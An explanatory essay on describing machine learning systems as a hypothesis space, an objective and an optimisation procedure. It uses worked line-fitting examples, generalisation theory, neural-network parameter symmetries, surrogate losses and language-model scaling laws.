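# Describing a learning system as a hypothesis space, an objective and an optimisation procedure

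## The three parts, defined on a small example

Machine learning is a way of producing computer programs from data instead of writing them by hand. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects emails that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, and runs an algorithm that turns this collection into a program for sorting new emails. Textbooks usually describe such an algorithm, or learning system, in three parts: a hypothesis space, which is the set of candidate programs; an objective, which is a function that gives each candidate a numerical score; and an optimisation procedure, which searches the set for a candidate with a good score.

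Much of learning theory starts from this description, and so do many arguments about how trained AI systems will behave. Fitting a straight line to a few points involves all three parts, and the arithmetic is short enough to do on paper.

### Fitting a line to four points

Suppose the data are four pairs (x, y): (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5). The task is to predict y from x.

The hypothesis space is the set of all straight lines, h(x) = a + bx. Each line is a hypothesis, specified by the values of two parameters, a and b. The system cannot produce the curve y = x², however much data or computing it uses, because that curve is not a line.

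The objective starts from a loss, meaning a penalty for a single prediction. The usual choice for this kind of problem is the squared error, (prediction − y)². Averaging it over the four points gives every line one number, the mean squared error:

L(a, b) = ¼ Σ (a + bxᵢ − yᵢ)²

A smaller loss is better. The line with a = 0 and b = 0 predicts 0 everywhere, so its errors (prediction minus y) are −1, −2, −4 and −5, and its loss is (1 + 4 + 16 + 25)/4 = 11.5.

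The optimisation procedure is gradient descent. The gradient of L is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and here there are two:

slope in a = 2 × average of (error)

slope in b = 2 × average of (error × x)

Gradient descent updates each parameter by subtracting its slope times a constant called the step size, which is 0.1 here. At the starting line the average error is −3, and the slope in a is twice that, −6. The products of error and x are 0, −2, −8 and −15, which average −6.25, so the slope in b is −12.5. Both slopes are negative, so both parameters increase, a to 0.6 and b to 1.25. The errors of this new line are −0.4, −0.15, −0.9 and −0.65, so the slopes are now −1.05 in a and −1.95 in b. The second step therefore ends at a = 0.705 and b = 1.445.

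| | a | b | slope in a | slope in b | loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | −6 | −12.5 | 11.5 |
| After step 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 | −1.05 | −1.95 | 0.354 |
| After step 2 | 0.705 | 1.445 | −0.255 | −0.27 | 0.069 |
| Best line | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last row comes from setting both slopes to zero and solving, which gives the best line directly. Gradient descent approaches that line gradually, and after fifty steps its loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum.

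Computing the full gradient takes almost no work with four points but a great deal with billions of examples. Practitioners with that much data use stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient at each step from one randomly drawn example or a small random batch. At the starting line the four points have gradients (−2, 0), (−4, −4), (−8, −16) and (−10, −30). Their average is the full gradient, (−6, −12.5), so a step using one random point equals the full gradient step on average. Individual steps vary a lot. Drawing the third point reduces the loss from 11.5 to 0.14, which is lower than the full gradient step achieves. Drawing the first point reduces it only to 10.34, and drawing the fourth overshoots and ends at 9.5.

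The four points are the training data. The line is meant to predict other points, so checking it requires test data, which are examples not used in the fitting. Suppose we held back a fifth point, (4, 6). The best line predicts 6.5 there, for a squared error of 0.25, five times its average on the training data. The line after two steps predicts 6.485, for a slightly lower squared error of 0.235, even though its training loss is worse. One test point can't establish which line is better in general, but such reversals are a known effect. Domingos points out in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (2012) that training error is only a stand-in for error on new data, so a search that stops short of the optimum sometimes returns the better predictor.

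We can change one part of this setup without changing the other two. If we replace the lines with cubic curves, one cubic passes through all four training points, so the training loss falls to zero, but that cubic predicts 3 at x = 4, for a squared error of 9. If we replace the squared error with the absolute error, the best line has a = 1 and b = 1.33 instead of a = 0.9 and b = 1.4. If we increase the step size to 0.3, the first step of gradient descent raises the loss from 11.5 to 26.5, and later steps raise it further.

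### The general form

Stripped of the particular numbers, the three-part description consists of:

- a set H of hypotheses;
- a function L_D from H to the real numbers, where the subscript D marks its dependence on the training data;
- an algorithm A that starts from some h₀ in H, produces a sequence h₁, h₂, h₃, … in H, and stops by some rule.

In most modern systems A works on parameters. Writing θ for the whole list of them, η for the step size and ∇L_D for the gradient, gradient descent is the rule

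θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_D(θₜ)

and stochastic gradient descent is the same rule with the gradient of the loss on one random example in place of ∇L_D, often with a step size that shrinks over time.

L_D is usually an average of losses over the training examples, and the name for that average is the empirical risk. The quantity people care about is the population risk, the average loss over the whole distribution that the data come from:

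R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)]

Nobody can compute R, because the distribution is unknown. The gap between R and the training loss matters because training data cover so few of the inputs a system will receive. Domingos gives the example of a spam filter that records which of 100,000 dictionary words an email contains. There are 2 to the power 100,000 possible inputs, so the odds of seeing a training email again are negligible.

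### Learners in general

There is a looser way to define a learning system, and it mentions none of the three parts. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define a learning algorithm simply as a function that takes a training set and returns a predictor. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, add a second input for randomness, so that a learner is a map

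F(D, r) = f

from training data D and a random element r to a predictor f. In the line example with gradient descent from a fixed start, r does nothing. With stochastic gradient descent, r is the sequence of random draws. For a neural network, r also includes the randomly chosen initial weights, which is one of the examples that Elisseeff and colleagues use. On a computer r comes from a number called the seed.

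The definition is broad. *A Mathematical Theory of Learning* (Alabdulmohsin, 2014) uses a closely related one, in which a learner is a probability distribution over hypotheses given the training set. It covers rules that return the median of the data, a single training example, or a hypothesis that ignores the data. A more useful example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts for a new x the y of the closest training point. On the four points above, it predicts 5 at x = 4. It has no parameters to adjust, and training consists of storing the data.

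One can prove things about learners at this level of generality. Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the difference between training error and error on new data using how much the predictor changes when one training example is removed. They took this approach partly because, for some algorithms, it may be impossible to describe the space of possible functions and assess its size. For the nearest-neighbour rule in classification, removing one of m training examples changes the expected loss on a new point by at most 1/m. Theories based on the size of the hypothesis space give no useful bound for this rule, since it can reproduce any labelling of its training points.

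So anyone who uses the three-part description further assumes that F, the map from data and seed to predictor, factors into H, L_D and A, and that a person can choose and study each more or less separately. This is plainly true for line fitting.

### Where the description came from

The three parts were not introduced together. Mitchell (1979), in *An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem*, treated forming a general concept from examples and non-examples as a search, and classified existing programs by their search strategies. A longer and better-known article followed in 1982. This work emphasised the candidates and the search. Vapnik's statistical approach in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) had nearly the opposite emphasis. He started from a set of functions and a loss, defined the population risk, and proposed minimising the empirical risk in its place.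 He deliberately set the algorithm aside, arguing that the field already had many algorithms but lacked a clear statement of the problem they were meant to solve.

Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, list model representation, model evaluation and search as the components of any data mining algorithm. They warn that this "reductionist view is not necessarily complete or fully encompassing", and credit a similar scheme to Cheeseman in 1990. Domingos made the formula well known in 2012 as "representation + evaluation + optimization". He omitted the warning and wrote that the thousands of available learning algorithms are combinations of just three components.

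Other authors divide a learning system differently. *Components of Machine Learning* (Jung, 2019) lists data, hypothesis space and loss, but not the optimiser. Abu-Mostafa's *Components of learning* lists only a hypothesis set and a learning algorithm, and treats the objective as part of the algorithm. Vapnik (2020), in a later talk, asked four questions: how to choose the loss, how to choose the set of functions, how to impose a structure on that set, and how to minimise over it. I don't think the number of parts matters much. These accounts disagree mainly over whether the optimiser is a component in its own right or just the means of solving a problem that the other components have already defined.

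AI safety research adopted this description largely unchanged. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) begins with a programmer who specifies an objective function and a learning algorithm that searches a space of parameters. It calls the criterion of that search the base objective. The paper's argument is about the model the search produces, but it describes the search itself in the standard textbook way.

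### What people use it for

Separating the three parts helps when comparing methods, because if two systems differ in only one part, that part is the likely cause of any difference in results. Vapnik reports an example using handwritten digits from US mail, with 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. A five-layer neural network trained to minimise the empirical risk got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. With the same architecture and a training method that included a special form of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the error was 4.1%, or about 20 fewer mistakes. The family of networks stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in how training chose among them.

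The three-part description also helps in proving guarantees. Suppose a hypothesis space contains 1,000 classifiers, and call one bad if it errs on more than 10% of new cases. The probability that a given bad classifier gets all of 100 independent training examples right is below 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Even if all 1,000 were bad, the chance that any of them got a perfect training score would be below 0.027. So any procedure that returns a classifier with a perfect training score returns a good one at least 97% of the time. This argument uses the size of the hypothesis space and the training error, but not the details of the search. Vapnik's theory extends it to infinite sets of hypotheses. The central condition is that, as the data grow, the empirical risk approaches the population risk for all hypotheses in the set at once. Vapnik reports that this condition is necessary and sufficient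 for empirical risk minimisation to be consistent, meaning that its risk converges to the lowest in the set.

The description also helps to locate faults. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split the excess error of a trained predictor, compared with the best possible one, into a sum of three terms:

- approximation error, because the best function in H is still not the best function there is;
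- estimation error, because training minimises the empirical risk and not the population risk;
- optimisation error, because the procedure stops before reaching the minimum.

A rough version of this works on the four points. After two steps the training loss is 0.069. About 0.019 of that comes from stopping early, and more steps would remove it. The remaining 0.05 is there because no straight line passes through all four points, and only a different hypothesis space would help. (The cubic shows the catch: it removes the 0.05 and does far worse on the test point. A larger H tends to lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error.)

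Bottou and Bousquet's results give a reason not to treat the parts as fully separate. They compare gradient descent with its stochastic version for predictors that depend linearly on their parameters and losses with a single minimum. The time gradient descent needs to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of training examples, while the leading term in the stochastic version's time does not depend on that number. When computing time is the limiting factor, the stochastic methods therefore give the best predictions on new data "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". Someone who ranked optimisers only by how closely they minimise a fixed L_D would pick the wrong one. Domingos mentions that the choice of optimiser also helps determine which hypothesis is selected when several share the best score.

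Some methods fit the description badly. *Components of Supervised Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich's course Introduction to Machine Learning, presents the three parts but cautions that some methods do not minimise a risk and that the hypothesis space of some models is very hard or impossible to write down.

Vapnik fits even the nearest-neighbour rule into this three-part description. To sort inputs into two classes, he takes a hypothesis space with two members, "always 0" and "always 1", and for each new input minimises the error rate over the training points close to it. The minimiser is the majority vote of those neighbours, which gives the k-nearest-neighbours method. The derivation is correct, but the objective is a different function for every input, the search is a count of votes, and a hypothesis space of two constants describes very little of what the method can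 represent.

Which learning systems have these three parts in a form that lets someone choose and study each one separately? When a system lacks them, what do we lose by using a clever enough definition to supply them anyway?

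## The hypothesis space: functions, parameters and what training can reach

For the straight lines fitted to four points, choosing a hypothesis and choosing the numbers a and b amount to the same thing. Each pair gives a different line, and gradient descent with a small enough step size can approach the best one from any of them. Neural networks are less tidy, and people use the phrase "hypothesis space" for three different sets:

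- the functions that the architecture can express with some setting of its parameters;
- the parameter settings themselves;
- the functions that a particular training procedure reaches from a particular start, with the data and computing time available.

In the general form, H refers only to the set of functions the system can express. Confusing this set with the parameter space or with the set of functions training can reach leads to mistakes about what a system can learn and why it predicts well.

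### Many parameter settings for one function

A network with one hidden unit and two parameters is enough to show the difference:

f(x) = v · max(0, wx)

The function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called ReLU. With w = 1 and v = 2, the network outputs 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise. It computes the same function with w = 4 and v = 0.5, or with any other positive w for which wv = 2. The rule that takes each parameter setting to its function is therefore many-to-one for this network. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this rule the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

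Larger networks have this redundancy in every hidden layer. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. So does swapping two units in the same layer, together with their weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d independent scaling factors and d! orderings for a layer of d units, which gives 3,628,800 orderings for ten units. Swapping units works for any activation function, but rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh because scaling their input does not scale their output by the same factor.

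These duplicates would be harmless if gradient descent changed the function in the same way from each of them. It doesn't. Take one training point at x = 1 with target y, write r for the residual y − f(1), and use half the squared error as the loss. The slopes are −rv in w and −rw in v. A step of size η therefore adds ηrv to w and ηrw to v, and to first order the product wv changes by ηr(w² + v²). Per unit of step size that is 5r from the setting (1, 2) and 16.25r from (4, 0.5). With y = 3 and a step size of 0.1:

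| Start (w, v) | f(1) at the start | Setting after one step | f(1) after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 2 | (1.2, 2.1) | 2.52 |
| (4, 0.5) | 2 | (4.05, 0.9) | 3.645 |

Both runs started from the same function with the same data and step size, but one falls short of the target and the other overshoots it. The current function alone therefore doesn't determine the next one. For neural networks, the optimisation procedure moves through parameter settings, and its path through H depends on which of the duplicate settings it is at.

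A well-known explanation of why networks predict well is that flat minima of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely matter, generalise better than sharp ones. But sharpness can change while the function stays the same. If y = 2, both settings have zero loss. The greatest curvature of the loss at such a minimum, a common measure of sharpness, is the same sum, w² + v². It is 5 at one setting, 16.25 at the other and about 10,000 at (100, 0.02), although all three give identical predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Another measure, the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, is infinite for every minimum the paper considers.

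This rules out certain measures of flatness as explanations, but the minima that training finds may still be flat in some better sense. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that rescaling does not affect, but adds that such measures still differ in how closely they track generalisation.

### Expressible and reachable functions

If the small network starts at w = −1 and v = 2 and all the training inputs are positive, the hidden unit outputs 0 on every one of them. Both slopes are then zero, so gradient descent never changes w or v. The function that outputs 2x for positive x is still in H, but training can't reach it from this starting point.

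*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functions that are realisable, given the architecture, from functions that are reachable, given the optimiser, the data and the rest of the training protocol. The paper's example is the recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, which people have cited as an advantage over transformers, the architecture behind current language models. But the gradient can shrink to almost nothing over a long sequence, so the recurrent networks that gradient descent can reach may not have this ability.

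A two-layer transformer can compute PARITY, the function that outputs 1 when a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes an explicit construction by Chiang and Cholak, but notes that standard gradient methods cannot use its design choices. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a reason PARITY is hard to learn. On long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. PARITY has no such strings, and the paper concludes that transformers cannot learn it for long enough inputs. The same argument applies to FIRST, which returns the first bit, so even simple functions can be unreachable by training.

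Other researchers use neural compilation to write a solution directly into a network's weights, then check whether training finds anything as good. According to *Mind The Gap* (2025), ordinary training misses such solutions even on fairly simple problems, and learns shallow parallel algorithms more easily than deep sequential ones.

A proof that an architecture can express some behaviour is therefore weak evidence that training will produce it, and a failed training run is also weak evidence that the architecture can't express it. The choices of H and optimiser are not fully independent either, because changing the optimiser can change which members of H training can reach in practice.

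### Capacity, and the experiment with random labels

The line-fitting example shows one reason to restrict H. The cubic passed through all four training points but did badly on the fifth. The usual advice, as Jung puts it, is to choose a space large enough to contain a good predictor but small enough to search efficiently. Learning theory adds a statistical reason for keeping the space small, and measures its size by what the set can fit.

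The best-known measure of a hypothesis space's capacity to sort inputs into two classes is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs, placed as favourably as possible, that the hypotheses in H can label in every possible way. Suppose each hypothesis is a threshold on a line, predicting 1 above some point and 0 below it. A single input can be given either label, but with two inputs no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. For straight lines dividing a plane it is 3. For any set of 1,000 classifiers it is at most 9, because ten inputs have 1,024 possible labellings and each classifier produces only one.

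Vapnik's condition is that training error approaches true error for all hypotheses in H at once. The main theorem, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, is that this condition holds for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension of H is finite. The smaller the VC dimension, the stronger the guarantee. The sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, so the VC dimension does not count parameters. It also does not measure how complicated the individual hypotheses are, since a short list of very intricate functions has a low VC dimension and the guarantee applies to it just as well.

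Large neural networks have far too much capacity for such guarantees to be useful. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* using CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 1,649,402 parameters correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images, without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network with the same training settings again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of guessing. They also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 parameters.

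Neither result contradicts the theory. A large VC dimension permits overfitting but doesn't predict it, so the theory could neither predict nor rule out the 85.75%. When given random labels, the same training procedure reached functions that fit pure noise, which is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small, low-capacity part of H. An explanation therefore has to distinguish between hypotheses that training can reach.

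### Why a very large space need not overfit

Since then, many researchers have replaced a hard limit on H with a preference among its members. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already covers this case. Give each hypothesis in a countable set a weight P(h), fixed before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, the following holds for every h at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

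R(h) ≤ training loss + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The size of H does not appear in the bound. Suppose a hypothesis that takes k bits to write down gets weight 2 to the power −k. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network that fits the training data and compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error of at most about 0.26. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, which raises the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Both networks can belong to the same H. Wilson reports that bounds of this type give meaningful guarantees for trained models with billions of parameters. Similarly, a polynomial of degree 150 with heavier penalties on its higher-order coefficients fits simple data sensibly and can also fit noise perfectly.

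The bound applies to a network that has already been trained and compressed, so it doesn't explain why training produces compressible networks. The parameter-function map is one candidate explanation. In the small ReLU network, every setting with negative w outputs 0 on all positive inputs. Half of the parameter plane therefore gives one very simple function on those inputs, while each function cx with nonzero c comes from only a curve in the plane.

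Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. When its parameters were set at random, some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequent ones had short descriptions by several measures of complexity. If all the functions were equally likely, even ten billion random settings would almost certainly not produce the same one twice. On a fitted curve, the most likely function has a probability of about 1% and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolated.

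To get from random networks to trained ones they needed a further assumption, which they state openly: that stochastic gradient descent picks roughly uniformly among the parameter settings with zero training error. Later tests of this idea disagreed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that the unfavourable test used at most 32 training examples and the favourable one used many more. They estimated, for small networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, how accurate a typical random setting is on test images once it fits all the training images. These are the results for their base network on handwritten digits:

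| Training images | Typical random setting that fits them | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so with 600 images the architecture and the data alone account for most of the improvement over guessing, and the optimiser accounts for the rest. The gap narrowed with more data in most of the comparisons. These proportions may differ in large networks with continuous weights.

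Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple". The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual hypothesis to low error. Wilson's bound doesn't really answer them, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour functions most people would call complicated. The guarantee comes from a highly weighted hypothesis fitting the data, so the claim that simple functions suit real problems remains an assumption about the world. That assumption is reasonable for photographs, but it can fail. Valle Pérez and colleagues' own network generalised poorly when the target function was complex. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that the strong simplicity bias of transformers helps them on noisy data, but that they often fail even to minimise the training loss on some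 complex targets when an easier shortcut is available.

### What is the hypothesis in a language model?

The weights of a language model fix a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to probabilities for the next token. That function is the hypothesis, by the definitions so far. But if a user puts a few worked examples of a new task into the prompt, the model can often perform the task with no change to its weights. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this in-context learning as an inner loop, in which the model adapts to the examples in the prompt, inside the outer loop of training.

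One can keep the weights as the hypothesis and treat the prompt as a long input. Turnbull and Simon (2026) give some support to this view in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They found that kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs under a fixed measure of similarity, can also learn linear regression from examples in a prompt. In-context learning therefore does not require a network that develops its own internal features. As training proceeded, the machines first generalised to new tasks and then drifted towards memorising the training tasks, so the kind of in-context learner one gets depends on when training stops.

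Alternatively, one can treat the prompt as a change to the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is exact for a transformer block, since removing the context and adding a suitable matrix to one layer's weights gives the same output. The matrix depends on the query, however, so in general no single set of new weights can replace the prompt. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight of 2. If the context raises the layer's input from 1 to 1.5 for one query, the output is 3, and a weight of 3 would give the same output without the context. If the context raises the input from 2 to 2.2 for another query, the output is 4.4, and the equivalent weight is 2.2. The paper also describes the sequence of updates as gradient descent, but notes that any sequence of additive weight changes can be written in that form.

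In prompt engineering, the weights stay fixed, the hypothesis space consists of candidate prompts, and the objective is the loss on a set of questions with known answers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. They also prove that the number of examples needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new questions grows in proportion to the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and equal weight on every 20-token prompt, the bound above limits the gap to about 0.33 with 1,000 examples and 0.11 with 10,000. The model's billions of weights don't affect this bound, provided that nobody used those examples to train them.

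How much a prompt can do depends on what it may contain. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad continuous class if it is given a suitable "soft" prompt, which is a list of freely chosen vectors instead of words. The prompt holds all the information about the task. It encodes a set of example points, and the network averages their values, giving more weight to those near the query. For prompts of ordinary text, however, Yu and colleagues prove that there are sets of questions for which no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers using prompts of limited length.

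Tools, memory and extra computation at the time of use further complicate the definition of a hypothesis. A transformer that cannot learn PARITY on long strings could still answer correctly by running a one-line program that counts the ones, or by writing out the running answer bit by bit, since each step needs only the previous answer and one new bit. Whether "the model" computes PARITY then depends on whether we count the program or the written steps as part of the hypothesis.

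I would decide what to include in the function based on the claim being made. A figure for pretraining loss describes the weights, with the training text as input. A prediction about how an assistant will behave concerns the weights together with its instructions, stored notes, tools and the amount of computation it is allowed. Even with the same weights, changing any of the others can give a different function from requests to responses, so test results for the old combination may not apply to the new one.

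## The objective in supervised learning and pretraining

The objective assigns each hypothesis a single number. People use "objective" for at least six different quantities, and a model that scores well on one can score badly on another. In the table below, h is a hypothesis such as a spam filter, ℓ is the penalty the designers want to assign to one prediction (say, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise), and s is a substitute penalty that gradient descent can reduce.

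| Quantity | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| What the designers want | G(h), which nobody has written down |
| Population risk | R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)] |
| Surrogate risk | Rₛ(h) = E[s(h(x), y)] |
| Empirical risk | (1/n) Σ s(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), over the n training examples |
| Batch loss | the same average over a few training examples drawn at random |
| Selection score | (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xⱼ), yⱼ), over m examples kept out of training |

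### From intent to batch loss

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats the designers' goal G as a function that scores every possible model. It argues that nobody can state G in full, because human preferences are vague and depend on context, so any formula leaves something out. Suppose one spam filter lets five spam emails through and loses no real ones, while another lets one through and loses two real ones. The second makes fewer errors, three against five. But if losing a real email is 20 times as bad as seeing a spam email, the first filter is better, with a weighted total of 5 against 41. The population can also be wrong, because spammers change their wording and a widely used model can alter the data it later receives.

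Gradient descent can't reduce the error rate directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no predictions, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Designers therefore train on a surrogate such as the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class.

Training replaces the surrogate risk with the empirical risk, which a network can drive to zero by memorising the training examples. Adding a regularisation penalty to the loss is one way to limit this. Bottou and Bousquet note that, with a suitable weight on the penalty, this is equivalent to minimising the loss alone over a smaller hypothesis space containing only the functions whose penalty is below some limit. One can therefore describe the same restriction as part of the objective or as part of H.

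A batch loss is a noisy estimate of the empirical risk. As with the gradients in the first section, the noise cancels over many batches, but only because the loss is an average over examples. Precision, the share of flagged emails that are spam, is not an average over all examples, so averaging it over batches can give the wrong value. If one batch has 1 correct flag out of 1 and another has 1 out of 9, the average of the two precisions is 0.56, but the precision over both batches combined is 0.2.

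Finally, choosing one model out of several using held-out data is also a small optimisation. Suppose 20 filters all have a true error rate of 10%, and a team measures each on 1,000 emails. If the measurements are independent, the lowest measured error rate will typically be about 8.2%. Measuring the chosen filter again on a separate test set, not used for the choice, removes this bias.

### A case where log loss and accuracy disagree

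Two models classify the same ten examples into two classes, and a prediction counts as correct if the model gives the true class a probability above one half.

| | Probability given to the true class | Errors | Mean log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.51 on all ten | 0 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.99 on nine, 0.01 on one | 1 of 10 | 0.47 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B has the lower log loss. B's loss is only 0.01 on each of its nine correct predictions and 4.6 on its one mistake. A's loss is 0.67 on every example because it is barely confident in any of its predictions. Someone who only acts on the predicted class would pick A on this evidence, and someone who needs to tell likely cases from doubtful ones might pick neither, since A is underconfident and B is overconfident. The log loss ranking is also sensitive to B's one mistake. If B had given the correct class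 a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 on that example, its mean log loss would be 0.70, and A would be better on both measures.

A low enough log loss guarantees high accuracy. Every error here has a log loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693, so the error rate is at most the mean log loss divided by 0.693. At a mean log loss of 0.01, at most 1.4% of predictions are errors. For B the limit is 68%, which is too loose to be useful. The function with the lowest population log loss gives the true probability of each class, and choosing the likelier class then makes the fewest errors possible, so the two measures agree at this ideal. They can disagree for models that fall short of it, so a team that trains on log loss but wants accuracy still has to measure accuracy.

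### Splitting the excess risk

The first section listed Bottou and Bousquet's three sources of error. To derive them, take one measure of risk R throughout and define four functions:

- f\*, the best function of any kind;
- h_H, the function in H with the lowest population risk;
- h_n, the function in H with the lowest empirical risk on n examples;
- h̃, the function that the optimisation procedure returns.

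Adding and subtracting the middle two gives

R(h̃) − R(f\*) = [R(h_H) − R(f\*)] + [R(h_n) − R(h_H)] + [R(h̃) − R(h_n)]

The brackets are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, which Bottou and Bousquet average over random training sets. The approximation error comes from the hypothesis space, and neither more data nor more computing time reduces it. The estimation error comes mainly from the objective, and the optimisation error from the procedure.

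Only the optimisation error can be negative, because f\* and h_H minimise the population risk R, while h_n minimises the empirical risk. Suppose y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the hypotheses are constants c, the loss is the squared error, and the training set is the single value y = 1. The population risk is 1 + c², which is lowest at c = 0. The empirical risk is lowest at c = 1, where the population risk is 2, so the estimation error is 1. One step of gradient descent from c = 0 with step size 0.25 ends at c = 0.5, where the population risk is 1.25. The optimisation error is then 1.25 − 2 = −0.75, so stopping early offsets three quarters of the estimation error.

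With limited data and computing time, the designers choose H, the number of examples n, and a tolerance ρ, which is how far above the lowest possible training loss the procedure may stop. If the data run out first, they can make ρ negligible, which leaves the usual trade-off between approximation and estimation. If time runs out first, they have to divide it among all three choices, because a larger H makes each step slower, more examples take longer to process, and a smaller ρ takes more steps.

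Bottou and Bousquet's simplest bound makes the sum of the last two errors proportional to ρ + √(d/n), for d parameters. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, this expression equals 0.11. Making the optimisation a hundred times more exact lowers it to 0.1001, while using four times as many examples lowers it to 0.06. So a rough optimiser that processes more data can reach a lower error than a more exact one. The analysis covers upper bounds for models that are linear in their parameters, with H held fixed, so for large neural networks it indicates the direction of the trade-off but not its exact size.

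### Next-token prediction in three parts

Pretraining a language model fits the three-part description well:

- the hypothesis space is the set of next-token predictors that a transformer with N parameters can express;
- the objective is the mean log loss, also called the cross-entropy, L(θ) = −(1/D) Σ ln p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), over D tokens of text;
- the optimisation procedure is a variant of stochastic gradient descent, usually AdamW, which adapts the step size of each parameter.

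Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the targets. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the mean loss is (1.61 + 2.30 + 0.69)/3 = 1.54. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, here 4.6, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor. Minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the compressed length, since an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, or about 6.6 bits in total for these three.

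Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. This minimum loss is the entropy of the text.

The error splits differently in pretraining, which usually passes over most of its text only once. Each batch is new, so its gradient estimates the slope of both the population risk and the empirical risk. The procedure never gets near h_n, the minimiser of the empirical risk. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla, therefore leaves h_n out and writes the loss as three terms: the entropy of text, an approximation term for the limited size of the model, and a single term for both the finite data and the unfinished optimisation.

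### Scaling laws

The paper then assumes that the last two terms shrink as powers of N and D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A fit to many training runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a team with a fixed budget can buy a larger model only by using less text. The middle row has Chinchilla's own size and data, and all three rows cost the same:

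| Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.134 | 0.111 | 1.934 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.052 | 0.241 | 1.983 |

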